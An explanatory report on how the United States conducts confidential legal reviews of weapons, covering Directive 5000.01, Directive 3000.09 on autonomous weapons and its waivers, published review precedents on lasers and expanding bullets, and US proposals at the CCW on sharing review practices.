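# The United States position that legal reviews of autonomous weapons should stay national and confidential

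## What a weapons review is and how the American practice began, 1974 to 2011

Before the United States acquires a weapon, a military or government lawyer checks whether it is consistent with the country's legal obligations. The government publishes the rules for these reviews but keeps the findings confidential by default. It encourages states to share information voluntarily "where appropriate". Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The government holds that they should be subject to national legal reviews, and it opposes a treaty to govern them.

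The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict and forbids some weapons outright. A state that intends to obey it has good reason to check a weapon before buying it and issuing it to soldiers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the 1949 Geneva Conventions, makes that check a treaty duty. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes those words to mean that a weapon cannot be judged by its design alone, since its lawfulness may depend on how soldiers use it. However, the state need only consider normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse.

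Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. It does not require states to publish the results of their reviews, and it creates no body to check them. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, however, parties must set up internal procedures, and other parties may ask about them.

### Best practice or legal duty

The United States is not a party to the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it. It could still have a duty to review weapons under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a general and consistent practice because they believe the law requires it. In written answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Department of Defense (2017) denied that customary law contains such a duty. It called reviews a "best practice" for implementing the weapons rules that do bind states.

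The department's argument rests largely on how few states have acted on Article 36, which it said was a new provision in 1977. It quoted the weapons-law scholar William Boothby, who wrote in 2009 that "relatively few states are believed to have systems" for reviewing weapons. It also cited a 2006 Red Cross study that identified only nine: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the department's view, the practice of so few states cannot create a customary rule, even if all nine acted out of a sense of legal obligation. A state that does not review its weapons therefore breaks no customary rule, though it would break one by using a weapon that customary law prohibits.

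The list supports the department's position more strongly than the department claimed. Eight of the nine states are parties to Additional Protocol I and have a treaty duty to review weapons, so their conduct shows little about what they think customary law requires. The ninth is the United States, which disclaims the duty. But the count covers only states known to have a review process, so it omits any that review weapons without announcing it. The figures were also eight and eleven years old by 2017.

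The Red Cross reaches the opposite conclusion without counting states. It holds that the duty arguably extends to every state, party or not, because the law forbids every state to use unlawful weapons and no state can faithfully comply with that ban without checking what it buys. This is a strong reason to conduct reviews but weaker proof of a separate legal duty, since a state could skip them and still field only lawful weapons. The Red Cross and American readings differ only on whether such a state, which would be unusual, has failed in a legal duty. Still, the difference matters in practice, because if no rule obliges a country to review its weapons, other governments have no legal ground for demanding to know how, or how well, it does so.

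### From occasional advice to a standing rule

American military lawyers gave opinions on weapons long before anyone formally required them to. During the First World War, the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General, the service's senior uniformed lawyer, advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. According to an Army history of 1920, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

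In hearings that a House of Representatives subcommittee published in 1974, George Aldrich, a State Department lawyer, said that a weapon needed clearance from the Judge Advocate General's office before it could enter development or production. General George Prugh, then the Army's Judge Advocate General, called this description "substantially correct" but qualified it heavily. He said he would be "less than candid" if he left the impression that every new weapon came before the lawyers. Many projects did not reach them in the early stages, he said, and he could not call the lawyers' opportunities to comment frequent.

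On 18 January 1974, the Pentagon's acting general counsel, L. Niederlehner, wrote to the subcommittee's chairman, Donald Fraser. He conceded that no department regulation established a formal procedure for analysing the lawfulness of new weapons, and said the department now intended to adopt one. He also discussed the lawfulness of the M-16 rifle, which American infantry had already carried for years.

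The Department of Defense issued Instruction 5500.15, *Review of Legality of Weapons Under International Law*, on 16 October 1974. It required the secretary of each military department to have his Judge Advocate General review all weapons intended to meet a military requirement, to establish that their intended use in armed conflict was consistent with American obligations. Three weeks later the department issued a wider directive on its law of war programme. The 1979 reissue of that directive, *DoD Law of War Program*, listed the instruction among its references.

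Sweden also set up a formal system in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. This timing gives some support to the American view that reviews are a national practice independent of the treaty. In 2017 the department described its 1974 procedures as an attempt to expand existing practice and make it more systematic. That description is fair, although according to Prugh there was not much existing practice.

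The department cancelled Instruction 5500.15 in February 1991 through a new acquisition instruction. By 1996, legal review was one step in a purchasing process that the reviewing lawyers did not run. Directive 5000.1, the main policy document for buying equipment, required the head of each Pentagon component to ensure that its general counsel or Judge Advocate General reviewed any potential weapon.

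### The text in force

The May 2003 version, by then numbered 5000.01, required the acquisition of "weapons and weapon systems" to be consistent with domestic law, treaties, customary international law and the law of armed conflict. The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), requires the acquisition to be consistent with domestic law, while "the resulting systems must comply" with treaties, custom and the law of armed conflict. It also replaces "weapon systems" with "information systems" in that passage. Both versions require an authorised attorney to review "the intended acquisition of weapons or weapons systems", and the only real change to that sentence is from "shall" to "must".

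The international-law test now applies to the finished system as well as to the decision to buy it, which arguably makes it a little stricter. The 2020 text's mention of information systems means that software that helps commanders find targets must comply with the law of war even if it is not itself a weapon, but the sentence on lawyers does not clearly require a legal review of such software.

Directive 2311.01, on the Law of War Program, covers compliance more broadly, including legal advice to commanders. Its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Program* (2006), left weapons reviews to the acquisition directive and related guidance. The department reissued the programme directive in July 2020, but the duty to have an attorney review a weapon's acquisition still comes from Directive 5000.01.

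Neither directive had been replaced by August 2026. *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, still listed Directive 5000.01 with a date of 9 September 2020 and one amendment from July 2022, and Directive 2311.01 with a date of 2 July 2020.

A November 2025 memorandum on faster acquisition gave officials 150 days to update the Defense Department's 5000-series instructions, according to a summary by the law firm Venable (2025). The memorandum took effect at once and overrides inconsistent policies, according to Parker Poe's *Defense Secretary Emphasizes Speed of Acquisition and Delivery* (2025). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a change to Instruction 5000.02, on the operation of the acquisition system, for 8 April 2026, around the deadline. It lists no change to Directive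 5000.01 after August 2022. Legal review is not obviously inconsistent with faster buying, and the department stated in 2017 that its streamlined procedures for urgent needs did not waive the review. The duty to review weapons therefore seems to have survived the memorandum, but it is unclear whether reviewers now get less time.

### Who conducts the review

When SIPRI asked about the American "review mechanism", the Department of Defense replied that it had no single one. The directive requires reviews, and the services write their own procedures. The Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force are each responsible for reviewing their own service's weapons, except that the Air Force's general counsel reviews its weapons in Special Access Programs, which have tighter security than ordinary classified programs.

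The Army's 1979 regulation required developers to give the lawyers a general description of the weapon, its mission and its desired effects. The Navy's instruction of September 2011 requires more detail. The command that wants the weapon sends the lawyers a memorandum with a list of all the weapon's parts, the number of people needed to operate it, the planned method of use, its effects on the human body and on objects, and any test data. The memorandum also compares the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons already reviewed.

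The U.S. Air Force replaced its 1994 instruction in July 2011 with one that covered cyber capabilities as well as weapons. The Army followed in 2019 with *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*, which extends to cyber weapons and to off-the-shelf and rapid purchases. Navy and Air Force rules both exclude ships, aircraft and other launch platforms from the definition of a weapon, so the review concerns what the platform carries.

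The reviewing lawyer gives an opinion and may recommend training or rules of engagement, but cannot alone attach conditions to a weapon's use. When SIPRI asked whether the opinion was binding, the department avoided a yes or no answer. It wrote that its policy was to comply with international law and that an acquisition that did not comply would be inconsistent with that policy. In a later answer, it stated more firmly that no one may acquire a weapon that has not met the legal requirements. Department-wide policy generally does not specify at what stage the review must take place. A service that wants a weapon another service has already cleared still needs its own review. For certain autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires approval by top Pentagon officials.

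### The three questions

Reviewers work from three questions in the department's *Law of War Manual*:

- Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering beyond what military necessity justifies?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, meaning that no one could use it consistently with the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and avoiding excessive civilian harm?
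- Does it fall within a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

The department's example for the second question is the bombs that Japan attached to free-floating, long-range balloons during the Second World War, which it treats as weapons designed to attack civilians. It puts "blind" weapons in the same category because nobody can direct them at a military objective with any certainty.

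A weapon that fails on any of these points is illegal per se, meaning the law prohibits its use in all circumstances. Most weapons are not illegal in this sense. A soldier who shoots an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight breaks the law, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon.

Lasers illustrate the difference between banning a weapon and regulating its use. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, however carefully they are used. It does not ban other laser weapons, but it obliges states to take feasible precautions against blinding people with them. If the plan for using one omitted those precautions, the reviewing lawyer would advise on training or other practical measures rather than reject the laser.

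The American review does not quite match Article 36, which refers to "some or all circumstances". The department starts from whether a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances. It treats targeting rules as generally not decisive, because whether an attack is lawful may depend on the facts of a particular operation. The Air Force's 2011 instruction excludes legal issues of use from the review altogether. But the department also told SIPRI that lawyers who have a weapon's intended concept of employment should generally check it against the targeting rules. How far the review departs from Article 36 in practice therefore probably depends on how much the reviewer learns about the planned use.

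Poor technical performance does not generally make a weapon illegal, and the department regards testing as prudent military practice that international law generally does not require. Reviewers generally do not consider human rights law. A substantial modification may call for a new review, but the department rejects the idea that the law of war can "evolve" in the abstract and make an existing weapon unlawful. The law can change in that way only if states take on a new obligation by treaty or custom.

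In 1988 the Army's Judge Advocate General issued a memorandum on lasers as antipersonnel weapons, which a military law journal reprinted. Sweden had recently failed to win support for a ban, and the Judge Advocate General reasoned that this failure amounted to an acknowledgement that such use was legal. In 1995 states adopted Protocol IV. The United States eventually joined it, and from then on an American lawyer reviewing a laser built to blind would have had to find it illegal per se.

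## Directive 3000.09 and the review of autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The rules described so far apply to every weapon the American services buy. In November 2012 the Department of Defense added further rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define an appropriate level. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed drones.

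### Two approvals, each with a legal review

An autonomous weapon must pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. In 2012 the approving officials were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

At the first stage, these officials judge only a design and a set of plans. The design must allow for human judgment. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. It must have safeguards against failure and tampering. The developers must have a plan for testing it under realistic conditions, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the department's general counsel.

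Before a weapon is fielded, the officials check that testers have assessed how it performs, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The service must have training and doctrine in place, and trained operators must find the controls easy to understand. Lawyers must also have completed another legal review, again with the general counsel's office.

The preliminary review addresses the problem General Prugh described in 1974, when many projects did not reach the lawyers in their early stages. The later review can use test data that did not exist at the time of the first. The officials who conduct the senior review may still reject a weapon that the lawyers have found lawful.

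### Exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 and kept its number. It exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
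- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack

The exemption for defending uncrewed craft was new in 2023. The 2012 directive already exempted a supervised gun that shot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The older exemption is easier to justify, since the crew could die if a human decided too slowly.

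Weapons exempt from the senior review still need a legal review, because a separate paragraph of the directive requires the service secretaries to ensure that lawyers review the acquisition or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. However, an exempt weapon may get only one legal review, because the requirement for two, one of them before development, is part of the senior review.

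Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, and only "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text dropped that exception and lists the legal reviews among the requirements that the Deputy Secretary may waive. It also lets any one of four senior officials request a waiver, whereas the earlier wording suggested that the three approving officials would request it together.

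The new clause probably does not let the department skip legal review entirely in an emergency, although it seems to when read alone. The waiver covers only the senior review and its requirements. The service secretaries' duty to ensure a legal review is in another part of the directive, and Directive 5000.01 imposes a similar duty. A waiver could still remove the preliminary legal review and perhaps the general counsel's role, leaving a single review by the service's own lawyers.

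Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the section does not require the department to publish it. The section also extends the department's reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

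### The 2023 revision and the order to revise it again

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handles requests for senior review, called the 2023 update "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He added that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Lawfare noted that many people, including some inside the department, had thought it did.

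Much of the new material helps officials follow the process. A flowchart shows whether a weapon needs senior review. A working group advises the services on the same question and supports the officials who conduct the review. Its members come from the department's policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff, and all must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

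Other changes add requirements. Before development, the officials must now verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also check that the weapon will operate only within an intended area as well as an intended time. Programmes that claim an exemption should document why they qualify. The directive keeps the two-stage approval and still does not define "appropriate levels" of judgment.

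On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for testing and for AI that complies with applicable law. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops.

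It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force in December 2026. A new directive could shorten or abolish the senior review, but it could not end legal reviews by itself, because Directive 5000.01 would still require them. The duty to tell Congress about waivers extends to any successor directive.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the department's existing senior review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill passes in that form, the department will no longer be able to drop the process by rewriting its own directive.

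### Objections to the directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the risks. The group and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive bans no weapon, leaves "appropriate levels" of judgment undefined and binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA. They also treated the waiver as a loophole carried over from 2012, although the 2023 wording is looser.

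Human Rights Watch is right that the 2023 text sets a weaker standard for how reliably weapons must work. The 2012 text said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text refers only to "sufficient confidence". However, no amount of testing could have met the old standard. The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore civilian harm from a strike on an intended target. This objection is less convincing, because the definition expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

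Its complaint about transparency is harder to answer. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The outlet inferred that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered. Outsiders can read the steps of the senior review but cannot tell whether any weapon has gone through it.

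### Autonomy under the general test

The United States explained how it applies the law of war to these weapons in papers for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. One of these, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), starts from the usual review questions and concludes that using autonomy to help operate a weapon is not illegal per se. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and autonomy does not by itself make a wound worse, so in practice most of the legal argument is about whether a particular weapon is inherently indiscriminate.

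A common objection to autonomous weapons is that software cannot judge whether a target is military or whether civilian losses would be excessive. The United States replies that the law requires people, not weapons, to make these judgments and to use weapons in a discriminate and proportionate way. Armed forces have long used homing missiles without expecting them to determine whether an attack is lawful. This is a good reply to the objection as stated, but it makes the operator's knowledge more important, because people can comply with the law only if they have a fair idea of what the weapon will hit.

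The 2017 paper leaves most targeting questions to be decided on the facts of a particular operation, as American reviews generally do. But it concedes that if engineers can program how a weapon will behave in a possible combat situation, it may be appropriate to consider the legal implications of that programming during development. A reviewer of autonomous weapons may therefore have to deal with questions that a reviewer of rifles could leave to commanders.

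The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) sets out three scenarios. In the first, autonomy helps a weapon hit a target the operator has already chosen. In the second, it gives the operator information for choosing a target. Whether the operator may rely on that information depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other evidence supports it, and how urgent the decision is.

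In the third scenario, the weapon selects and engages targets that the commander did not know about when activating it, as when a defensive system shoots down incoming rockets. The United States compares such weapons to anti-tank mines, which a commander can lawfully lay without a specific tank in mind. The comparison shows that the law does not always require a person to pick each target, but mines have caused enough civilian harm that special rules govern them.

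### A missile that recognises radars

The 2019 paper illustrates the first scenario with a missile fired at an enemy air-defence system. The operator identifies the system and launches the missile, which detects electromagnetic emissions and compares them with a stored library of such systems' signals. When it finds a match, it guides itself to the target.

Suppose testers fire the missile at a mock enemy radar with civilian transmitters nearby. If the recognition software only makes an already lawful missile more accurate, the United States considers relying on the software clearly appropriate. If the software behaves erratically and the missile hits civilian objects at random, the weapon appears to be inherently indiscriminate and so illegal per se. The paper gives no error rate that separates the two cases.

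The department's general approach suggests answers for some results in between. A missile that often fails to find the radar and falls on empty ground is a poor weapon, but its failures do not make it indiscriminate. Another missile might work well in open desert but confuse military radars with those of a civilian airport. Under the 2017 paper, the reviewer considers whether the weapon can comply with the law in any set of circumstances, and in particular in its intended use. This missile could pass if the services planned to use it only in the desert, and the reviewer could recommend training to keep it away from airports. If the services planned to use it near airports, the same test result would count heavily against it.

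Whether the missile needs senior review also depends on its planned use. It is generally semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, when forces fire it at a radar that an operator has selected. It becomes autonomous when they fire it into an area to find and attack any enemy radar there, because the 2023 directive does not count a general class of targets as a target that the operator has selected. Commanders may not switch from the first use to the second without the required approval. The 2019 paper warns of "unanticipated problems" when forces use a weapon in ways its developers and testers did not contemplate.

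### Testing, and software that changes after approval

The United States maintains that the law of war does not require testing "as such", even though the missile's legality depends on test results. These positions are compatible because the law forbids the use of indiscriminate weapons but leaves each state to decide how to identify them.

This argument works better for simple weapons than for recognition software. A lawyer can learn a good deal about a bullet from its design and from experience with similar ammunition, but the design of software trained on examples reveals much less about what it will mistake for a target. Without test results, the reviewer would often have little basis for saying whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, so a serious review requires testing even though the law may not.

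The United States replies that states already have "every incentive to develop reliable systems". They do have a military reason to prevent many errors, since a missile that homes in on a weather radar leaves the enemy's air defences intact. But military and humanitarian interests can diverge over how strong the evidence should be before the software attacks. If missing an enemy radar could get a pilot killed, developers have a reason to accept weaker evidence and more mistaken attacks on civilian transmitters.

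The United States treats poorly performing weapons as generally lawful. It also holds that accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even when they kill civilians, and that commanders should be judged on the information they had at the time. These rules are fair to a commander whose weapon was tested but fails unexpectedly. They protect civilians less if nobody tested the weapon properly, because a commander who was told little about its faults is harder to blame. The safeguard is the department's own testing policy, which it can change.

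Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon. Under the American test, Amodei's judgment would not by itself make a weapon that used one illegal. A reviewer would still need to know what kinds of mistakes the weapon made and whether its users could prevent those mistakes from harming civilians.

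Changes after approval make legal review harder, because a lawyer reviews a particular version of the software. The 2023 directive calls for further testing when software changes, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test office, and for legal review of modifications. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval.

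The directive does not say who decides whether a difference is substantial. The working group can advise, but only when a service asks. The weapon must also be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour, which means the version in use may soon differ from the one the lawyers examined.

Adding a new enemy radar to the missile's signal library may be a small update, but it could change what the missile hits if the new signal resembles that of a civilian radar. The update would not trigger a senior review as long as the missile remained semi-autonomous. Whether lawyers reviewed the missile again would depend on whether the service considered the update a modification that required legal review. A series of updates could also add up to a substantial change without any one of them seeming large enough to review.

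The definition of a weapon system can also affect which software gets legal review. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the chain of software that leads from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more targeting software, and probably more updates to it, under legal review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Neither approach would settle how large a change must be to require a new legal review.

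For now, repeated testing is the most practical way to catch a harmful update. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The 2023 directive puts that office in charge of much of the retesting, so a cut that large would make lawyers more likely to rely on test results from software no longer in use.

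## Why the findings stay confidential and what is offered instead, 2015 to 2020

The United States generally does not publish its legal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which version of a weapon's software the lawyers examined or what they concluded. The Department of Defense gave its fullest explanation in 2017, when SIPRI asked who could see the records of review decisions. The department replied that records of legal advice "are generally not made public" because lawyers give the advice in confidence as part of the government's deliberations, and because a review may contain classified information, trade secrets or other confidential commercial information.

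The need for confidential advice applies to every review. The other two reasons, protecting commercial and classified material, apply only to reviews that contain such material, and mainly to the parts that contain it. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, has exemptions for all three kinds of material, but it also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

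### What each reason protects

Confidentiality lets lawyers be frank. A lawyer who expects other governments to read an opinion may leave out doubts about the weapon or mention them only in conversation. Developers may also delay asking for advice, so lawyers see projects later than they should.

The department wants to protect the advice itself, so blacking out a few lines would not help much. A short statement published after the department decides to buy a weapon would do less harm. It could give the answers to the three review questions and the main reasons for them without revealing which lawyer had doubts or which options officials rejected.

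Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Navy lawyers receive a list of all a weapon's parts, which a competitor might like to see. But a lawyer can explain why a bullet does not cause superfluous injury without describing how the manufacturer makes it. Autonomous weapons are harder, because a company may treat the test results for its recognition software as proprietary, and those results may be the best evidence of whether the weapon is indiscriminate. A summary could still describe the kind of testing without giving the figures.

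Regulators of civilian products face a similar problem. The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic studied European Union and British rules on products such as medicines and pesticides. In April 2016, the group reported that the initial findings supported considering whether to publish certain results or processes of weapons reviews.

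Classification is the best reason for withholding the details of an autonomous weapon. Suppose the review of a radar-seeking missile records that its software mistakes a type of civilian transmitter for a military radar. An enemy who read this could use such transmitters as decoys, which would make the missile less effective and more dangerous to civilians. The department could remove the test results before releasing the review, but outsiders need those results to judge whether the lawyers were right. Even a summary might reveal too much. If it showed that lawyers had approved the missile only for open desert, an enemy would have a reason to put its radars near airports.

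The department has less apparent reason to withhold annual totals of how many weapons its lawyers reviewed and how many they rejected. Totals would not reveal designs, test results or legal advice about a particular weapon, unless the numbers were so small that readers could guess which weapon was involved. Readers could learn whether the lawyers ever reject a weapon, though not whether their judgments are correct.

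### Who can read a review

In its answers to SIPRI, the Department of Defense listed seven public documents that contain the rules for legal reviews: three directives, the *Law of War Manual*, and a regulation or instruction from each of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Anyone can read what the Navy's lawyers must receive before they review a weapon, but generally cannot find out what they received or how they assessed it.

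The reviews circulate mainly among the Defense Department's lawyers. The Army and Navy keep permanent files of their opinions, and lawyers often share reviews with colleagues in other services who may have to assess similar weapons. They also often ask other legal offices in the department to concur. Lawyers outside the service that wants the weapon therefore see the opinion, although they work for the same department.

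Congress has some access, since the department's reports to it on lethal autonomous weapons must now cover legal reviews. But a report about a review need not include the lawyer's opinion, so it is unclear how much the committees see. The department's wish to protect confidential advice is a more likely obstacle than classification, because members of Congress can receive classified information.

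### The reviews that became public

The Army's 1988 memorandum on antipersonnel lasers is the fullest example of published legal reasoning. Much of the text is also available in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The Army's lawyers considered the general question of whether using a laser to blind an enemy soldier would cause unnecessary suffering, and stated that they were not reviewing a particular weapon.

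The lawyers concluded that it would not. Bullets, mines and shell fragments had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and often killed as well, so the lawyers considered laser injuries more humane. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because a laser rangefinder aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but a soldier walking ten metres away would be protected from a laser aimed at him.

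Because the Army published this reasoning, others can dispute it. In study questions printed with the memorandum, the ICRC points out that conventional weapons do not always kill, which weakens the claim that lasers are more humane. The comparison with shell fragments is also flawed because an army with lasers built to blind could blind many more soldiers than fragments do.

The other example is a review of expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and cause larger wounds. In 2013 the Defense Department, working with the State Department, reconfirmed its view that an 1899 declaration banning these bullets did not reflect customary law. The Defense Department treats them as illegal only if their design is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. It published a summary of the review in the *Law of War Manual*, which supports this view by noting that police forces widely use such bullets.

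These two cases show that the department can publish legal conclusions when it wants to. However, both concern general questions about a class of weapons, which lawyers can discuss with little reference to trade secrets or classified test results. Both also supported the American position, so they do not show how the department would handle an unfavourable finding.

According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a humanitarian group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a third document, a 1994 Army legal review of a laser weapon that was close to production. The group cited the review to show that the weapon could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) and called for an end to such programmes.

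The department was already under pressure to reconsider its policy on lasers. In early 1995 the American commander in Somalia, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, had forbidden his forces to use experimental lasers to dazzle or temporarily blind people. Two members of Congress had also taken up the issue. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, as Human Rights Watch reported, although the department's lawyers had found intentional blinding lawful.

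It is unclear how much the released review contributed to that decision. The review gave critics facts about a real weapon that they could not have found in a directive. It also disclosed the weapon's range, which supports the department's concern about security. The Army released it anyway, presumably because officials thought it was safe to do so or had no lawful ground to refuse.

The department's answers to SIPRI mention legal opinions on armour-piercing ammunition, lasers and expanding bullets, but none on an autonomous weapon. No published legal review of an American autonomous weapon is widely known, though the services may have released one in response to a records request.

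### An offer to share methods

In Geneva, the United States offered other states advice on how to review weapons. Michael Meier (2014), speaking for the American delegation in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, suggested that talks on weapons reviews could produce a set of best practices. He hoped states might agree on them in time for the CCW's 2016 review conference.

The U.S. delegation explained its review system at a meeting of experts in April 2015. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) said that a robust policy process could reduce the risks of developing new weapons, and promised that the delegation would explain its review processes and standards during the week.

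Three days later the U.S. Delegation (2015) described the three questions American lawyers ask about any weapon and said that the same approach "applies equally" to autonomous ones. It rejected the argument that the Martens Clause prohibits autonomous weapons as a class. The clause appears in several law of war treaties and refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no specific rule covers. The delegation considered it relevant to the ethical debate but said it does not ban any particular weapon.

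The delegation also argued that people can accurately discuss the effects and ethics of autonomous weapons only by considering a particular weapon, use and context. This is a good argument for reviewing weapons case by case, but it also makes the drawbacks of confidentiality more serious. If the delegation is right, outsiders who cannot read a weapon's review lack information they need to discuss it accurately.

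Mary Wareham (2015), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, writes in *Report on Activities* that by the end of the week the United States was calling for an agreed document on a review process for all weapons, possibly as best practices or a political declaration. The United States described the document as an interim step that would not replace further talks on autonomous weapons.

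A year later, Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, asked the review conference to begin work on such a document. It would not be legally binding and would cover legal, policy, technical and operational practices. In a separate statement, the U.S. Delegation stressed that it used the term "weapons review" to mean more than a legal review. Meier said the document would help ensure "consistency and quality" in all states' reviews without endorsing the development of autonomous weapons. The proposal did not ask states to publish their findings.

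Other governments disagreed over openness, according to Wareham. Germany and Sweden supported measures to share information, and the Netherlands wanted to discuss peer review. China, India, Russia and Belarus called a focus on transparency premature. India worried that discussing transparency alone would legitimise the production of autonomous weapons, while Russia doubted that states developing them would give up a competitive advantage by being open. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, saw no need to discuss legal reviews because it considered them a "purely national exercise". Several governments therefore joined the United States in treating reviews as a national matter, but for different reasons.

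### The seven good practices

The review conference set up the GGE, which later adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One of these repeats the duty in Article 36 to review new weapons. In the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the government proposed seven good practices for applying that principle to autonomous weapons:

1. Consult lawyers regularly during development, and have them check modifications and significantly different new uses.
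2. Adapt the advice to the stage of development, from early guidance to a formal opinion at the end.
3. Consider the state's own legal obligations and whether the weapon's intended or expected uses can comply with them.
4. Consider whether the weapon is illegal per se, which may involve comparing it with existing lawful weapons.
5. Advise developers to consider ways to reduce harm to civilians.
6. Understand the weapon's likely effects in different settings, on the basis of realistic testing.
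7. Share good practices or legal reviews of particular weapons "where appropriate", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions.

Some of these practices go beyond what the department described in 2017, when it said only that an extensive modification might need a new review. Under the 2020 proposal, lawyers should examine any modification for legal issues. A service that followed this advice would have lawyers at least look at an update to the radar-seeking missile's signal library. The advice on testing is also firmer than the department's 2017 position.

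Comparing a new weapon with existing ones is useful, but the result can depend on what the lawyer compares it with. In 1988, for example, the Army compared lasers with shell fragments. For an autonomous weapon, the lawyer might choose an old homing missile, a mine or a human soldier, and these have very different records of harming civilians.

The proposal for a formal opinion at the end of development also weakens the case for keeping every review confidential. The United States wrote that such opinions can "memorialize relevant conclusions and analysis" and help lawyers with later reviews. Because a final opinion is more a record of a decision than of a lawyer's private doubts halfway through a project, publishing a summary of it would discourage frank advice less than publishing the earlier drafts would.

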